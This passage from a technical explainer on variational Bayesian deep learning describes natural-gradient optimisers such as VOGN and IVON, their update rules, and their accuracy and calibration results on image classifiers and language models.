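*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) attributes the unsatisfactory results to standard optimisers, and says these results led people to believe that the variational objective itself was inferior. Natural-gradient methods can be used to test this explanation because they keep the mean-field Gaussian and the free energy but change how training adjusts the means and variances. If treating weights as independent were the main cause of poor accuracy, changing the optimiser would not help much.

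### Steps scaled to each weight's uncertainty

Graves's method and Bayes by Backprop adjust means and standard deviations as if they were ordinary network weights. But the same step can change one weight's distribution much more than another's. Moving a mean by 0.01 hardly changes the distribution of a weight whose standard deviation is 1, but it shifts the distribution of a weight whose standard deviation is 0.001 by ten standard deviations. Natural-gradient methods account for this because they measure a step by how much it changes the distribution.

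Suppose there are $N$ training cases and the prior has mean zero and precision $p$. Let $g$ and $h$ be the average slope and curvature of the loss per case, for weights drawn from the approximate posterior. A natural-gradient step of size $\rho$ is then

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\leftarrow(1-\rho)\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\rho\,(Nh+p),\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu-\rho\,\sigma^2\,(Ng+p\mu).$$

The precision moves part of the way towards the prior precision plus the curvature from the data. The mean then moves in proportion to the new variance, so the steps are larger for uncertain weights. In the earlier example with one weight and four observations, $p=1$, $N=4$ and $h=1$. One full step from the prior, where $g=-1$, gives a precision of 5 and a mean of $0.2\times4=0.8$, which match the exact posterior.

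Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, used a version called VOGN (variational online Gauss–Newton). Leaving out momentum and some safeguards, one update goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the current Gaussian.
2. Find the gradient for each example in the minibatch separately.
3. Square these gradients and average the squares, as an estimate of the curvature.
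4. Mix the result into a running average $s$ for each weight.
5. Move each mean against the average gradient (including the prior's pull), divided by $s+p/N$.
6. Set each weight's variance to $1/(Ns+p)$.

Adam also keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight and uses it to scale the steps. However, it averages the gradients over the minibatch before squaring them, and divides by the square root of the running average. If the two examples in a minibatch have gradients of 3 and −3, Adam records 0 and VOGN records 9.

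Graves had used the same squared gradients in place of curvature. With a fixed prior, his variances and VOGN's settle at the same values if the means are the same, so VOGN keeps the bias in Graves's rule. Graves moved each variance towards its value by small gradient steps, while VOGN calculates it from the running average and also uses that average to scale the steps for the means. VOGN's results therefore help to show how much harm the bias did.

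### The first results on ImageNet

Osawa and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
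| SGD | 82.6 | 67.8 | 0.067 | 44 |
| Adam | 81.0 | 66.4 | 0.064 | 44 |
| MC dropout | 73.0 | 65.6 | 0.012 | 46 |
| VOGN without weight noise | 85.3 | 65.8 | 0.128 | 63 |
| VOGN | 73.9 | 67.4 | 0.029 | 76 |
| Gaussian with correlations (Noisy K-FAC) | 72.3 | 66.4 | 0.080 | 179 |

VOGN was nearly as accurate as SGD and better calibrated. It overfitted much less than a version without weight noise. Modelling correlations between weights in the same layer brought no benefit in these experiments, but Osawa and colleagues found that method slow to tune and trained it for fewer passes over the data.

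The result depended on 128 processors, each of which drew its own weights, so every update averaged over 128 weight samples. Graves had used one. VOGN also did less well on some smaller problems. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 84.3%, against 86.0% for Adam, although its calibration error was half as large.

Bayes by Backprop, which uses the same family of Gaussians and has unbiased gradients, did much worse than VOGN. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, it reached 64.6% accuracy after 800 passes through the data, while VOGN reached 67.3% after 210. Osawa and colleagues couldn't successfully train their larger networks with it.

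### A cheaper estimate of curvature

Deep-learning software normally returns only the average gradient for a minibatch, so VOGN's separate gradients made each pass between 1.7 and 4.4 times as slow as with Adam. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed this cost with a method called IVON (improved variational online Newton). It estimates curvature from the average gradient $\hat g$ and the noise already added to the weight:

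$$\hat h=\hat g\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

This is the reparameterised gradient in another form, so it is unbiased but noisy. It can also be negative. IVON deals with the noise by averaging over a very long period, typically giving each new estimate a weight of only 0.00001. A small extra term keeps the running average positive. The variance is then

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{\lambda(h+\delta)},$$

where $h$ is now the running average, $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ is the "effective sample size". Setting $\lambda=N$ gives the ordinary free energy. A larger $\lambda$ has the same effect as reducing the weight of the complexity cost.

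IVON stores a mean and two running averages for each weight, which is as many numbers as Adam stores. IVON computes the variance from one of those averages, so the only extra work is drawing the noise and a little arithmetic. Training times were the same for a small image classifier. For the language model GPT-2, IVON took 18.5 hours instead of 15.0 with 125 million weights, and 44.7 instead of 37.5 with 355 million. Shen and colleagues suggest that unoptimised code may explain part of the difference.

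They also compared ways of estimating curvature within the same optimiser, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The new estimate gave 92.6% accuracy and Graves's rule, which squares each example's gradient separately, gave 92.4%, so the bias in his rule did little harm in this test. Squaring the minibatch's average gradient, as Adam does, gave only 88.8%. Gradients from different examples partly cancel when averaged, so this method underestimates the curvature and adds too much noise to the weights.

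### Large networks trained from scratch

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with SGD and with AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. They made predictions with IVON in two ways, using either the mean weights alone or an average over 64 weight samples:

| Data and network | AdamW accuracy (%) | SGD accuracy (%) | IVON accuracy, means (%) | IVON accuracy, samples (%) | SGD calibration error | IVON calibration error, means | IVON calibration error, samples |
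|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 64.1 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-20 | 46.6 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |

SGD is the stronger baseline for these image classifiers, and IVON beat it by about a point or less on the first two. The mean weights account for most of IVON's accuracy, so the Gaussian matters mainly as a source of noise during training. Averaging over samples usually improved calibration a great deal, so the learned variances are useful for prediction too. Averaging made calibration worse only on the smallest network.

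Shen and colleagues measured GPT-2's performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). IVON reduced perplexity from AdamW's 18.1 to 17.9 with 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 with 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 with 773 million. The last reduction is a gain of 0.03 nats per token. They took AdamW's settings from earlier work but tuned IVON's on a smaller model, which may have favoured IVON slightly. Even so, a mean-field Gaussian had matched AdamW on a network more than 5,000 times the size of the one Graves used for speech.

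Their comparison on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-20, is a better test of the optimiser. They gave Bayes by Backprop the same initial Gaussian as IVON and did not reduce the complexity cost:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9 | −0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | −0.289 | 0.053 |
| VOGN | 92.4 | −0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7 | −0.219 | 0.008 |
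| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6 | −0.198 | 0.014 |
| Mixture of five IVON Gaussians | 94.4 | −0.179 | 0.029 |

Changing the optimiser while keeping the weights independent raised accuracy by 1.6 points and greatly improved the log-likelihood and calibration. Independence was therefore not the main obstacle to accuracy here. But Bayes by Backprop was less than a point behind SGD, so even the older method could train this network reasonably well from a good starting point.

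These scores do not measure how close IVON's Gaussian is to the exact posterior. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks of the 2021 competition that judged entries against HMC, but it used a mixture of several Gaussians. On badly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a Gaussian with some correlations, fitted to the weights visited during ordinary training, clearly beat IVON.

### Fine-tuning language models

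Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, applied IVON to fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained model's weights fixed and adds to some of its weight matrices the product of two thin matrices, which are all that training adjusts. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, on six sets of reasoning questions. The table gives averages over the six, with the calibration error in percentage points:

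| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | −1.74 |
| Laplace approximation with correlations | 79.2 | 8.2 | −0.55 |
| Bayes by Backprop, means | 80.1 | 10.9 | −0.65 |
| Bayes by Backprop, samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | −0.52 |
| IVON, means | 80.8 | 13.3 | −0.80 |
| IVON, samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | −0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate method and added less than 1% to the time for each training step, but the older variational method and the Laplace approximation were better calibrated. This comparison is also not a clean test of independence, because multiplying two random matrices produces correlated changes in the model's weights, as in the argument about depth. The method with Bayes by Backprop treats only one of the two matrices as random.

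Cong and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to solve school mathematics problems. With a majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem, accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW and 68.7% with IVON. With 512 attempts, spread over 64 sampled models, the gain was 3.7 points.

Several of these researchers had also developed IVON, so their comparisons are not independent. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) also puts the extra computation at about 1%. In its experiments, averaging over eight weight samples gave better calibration than using the mean weights, with almost no change in accuracy. The paper warns that some settings need to be chosen carefully.

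### Why the starting variance matters

Both optimisers rely on settings that keep the weight noise small. On ImageNet, Osawa and colleagues counted each image as five because training used randomly altered copies, which reduced the complexity term to a fifth of its usual size relative to the data term. They found that the exact number mattered little if they also tuned the prior.

They also added a "damping" constant to the curvature. With their ImageNet settings, it contributes about 640 to the precision of every weight, compared with 133 from the prior. A weight that the data don't constrain at all would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.036, when the free energy would favour the prior's 0.087. Shen and colleagues removed the damping and set $\lambda=N$ in most experiments, so they kept the complexity cost at full weight. Their results nonetheless depended strongly on the starting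 variance. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, their settings imply these starting standard deviations:

| Starting standard deviation | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 9.9 | 0.003 |
| 0.044 | 86.7 | 0.102 |
| 0.014 | 92.3 | 0.039 |
| 0.006 | 92.7 | 0.007 |
| 0.002 | 92.3 | 0.033 |

With the largest starting noise, the network gave all ten classes about the same probability for every image, so its predictions were useless even though they were very well calibrated. Hinton and van Camp's network behaved similarly when its output did not depend on its inputs.

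The initial curvature also has a lasting effect because IVON's running average changes so slowly. It still had a weight of $e^{-2}$, or 14%, in the average after the roughly 200,000 updates of the CIFAR-10 runs, and 37% after the 100,000 updates of GPT-2 training. For a network parameter with no effect on the loss, the free energy is lowest when the parameter's standard deviation equals the prior's, which is 0.32 with the CIFAR-10 settings. Under IVON's update, it would be about 0.017 at the end of training.

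IVON can therefore stop well short of the Gaussian with the lowest free energy, and this may be part of why it works. In Trippe and Turner's experiment, predictions got worse as the free energy kept falling and hidden units switched off. Keeping the variances small makes it harder for unused weights to return to the prior, as they do when units switch off. IVON's success shows that training can find a mean-field Gaussian that predicts well, but not that the one with the lowest free energy predicts well.

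Fine-tuning usually departs further from the plain objective. Shen and colleagues used a larger $\lambda$ on very small datasets, where it improved performance and made the short training runs more stable. Cong and colleagues pruned the 10% of trained parameters with the highest variance by setting them to zero, and found this essential for good results. On university-level science and mathematics questions, which differed from those used for fine-tuning, dividing the sampling variance by five raised accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and barely changed calibration. That gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but the pruning result suggests that the most uncertain parameters were too noisy for good predictions.

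*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON for reinforcement learning and explicitly uses $\lambda$ to control noise, with smaller values giving more varied outputs. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) instead relies on the optimiser to regularise the network. The method's test error on image classification was similar to that of other Bayesian methods, though ensembles were more accurate.

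IVON matched or beat standard optimisers on ImageNet and GPT-2 with the complexity cost at full weight, so the objective does not always need an explicit correction. But no experiment here shows that fully minimising the free energy would preserve that accuracy. A direct test would be to run IVON from several initial variances until the variances stopped changing, tracking both the free energy and the test log-likelihood.
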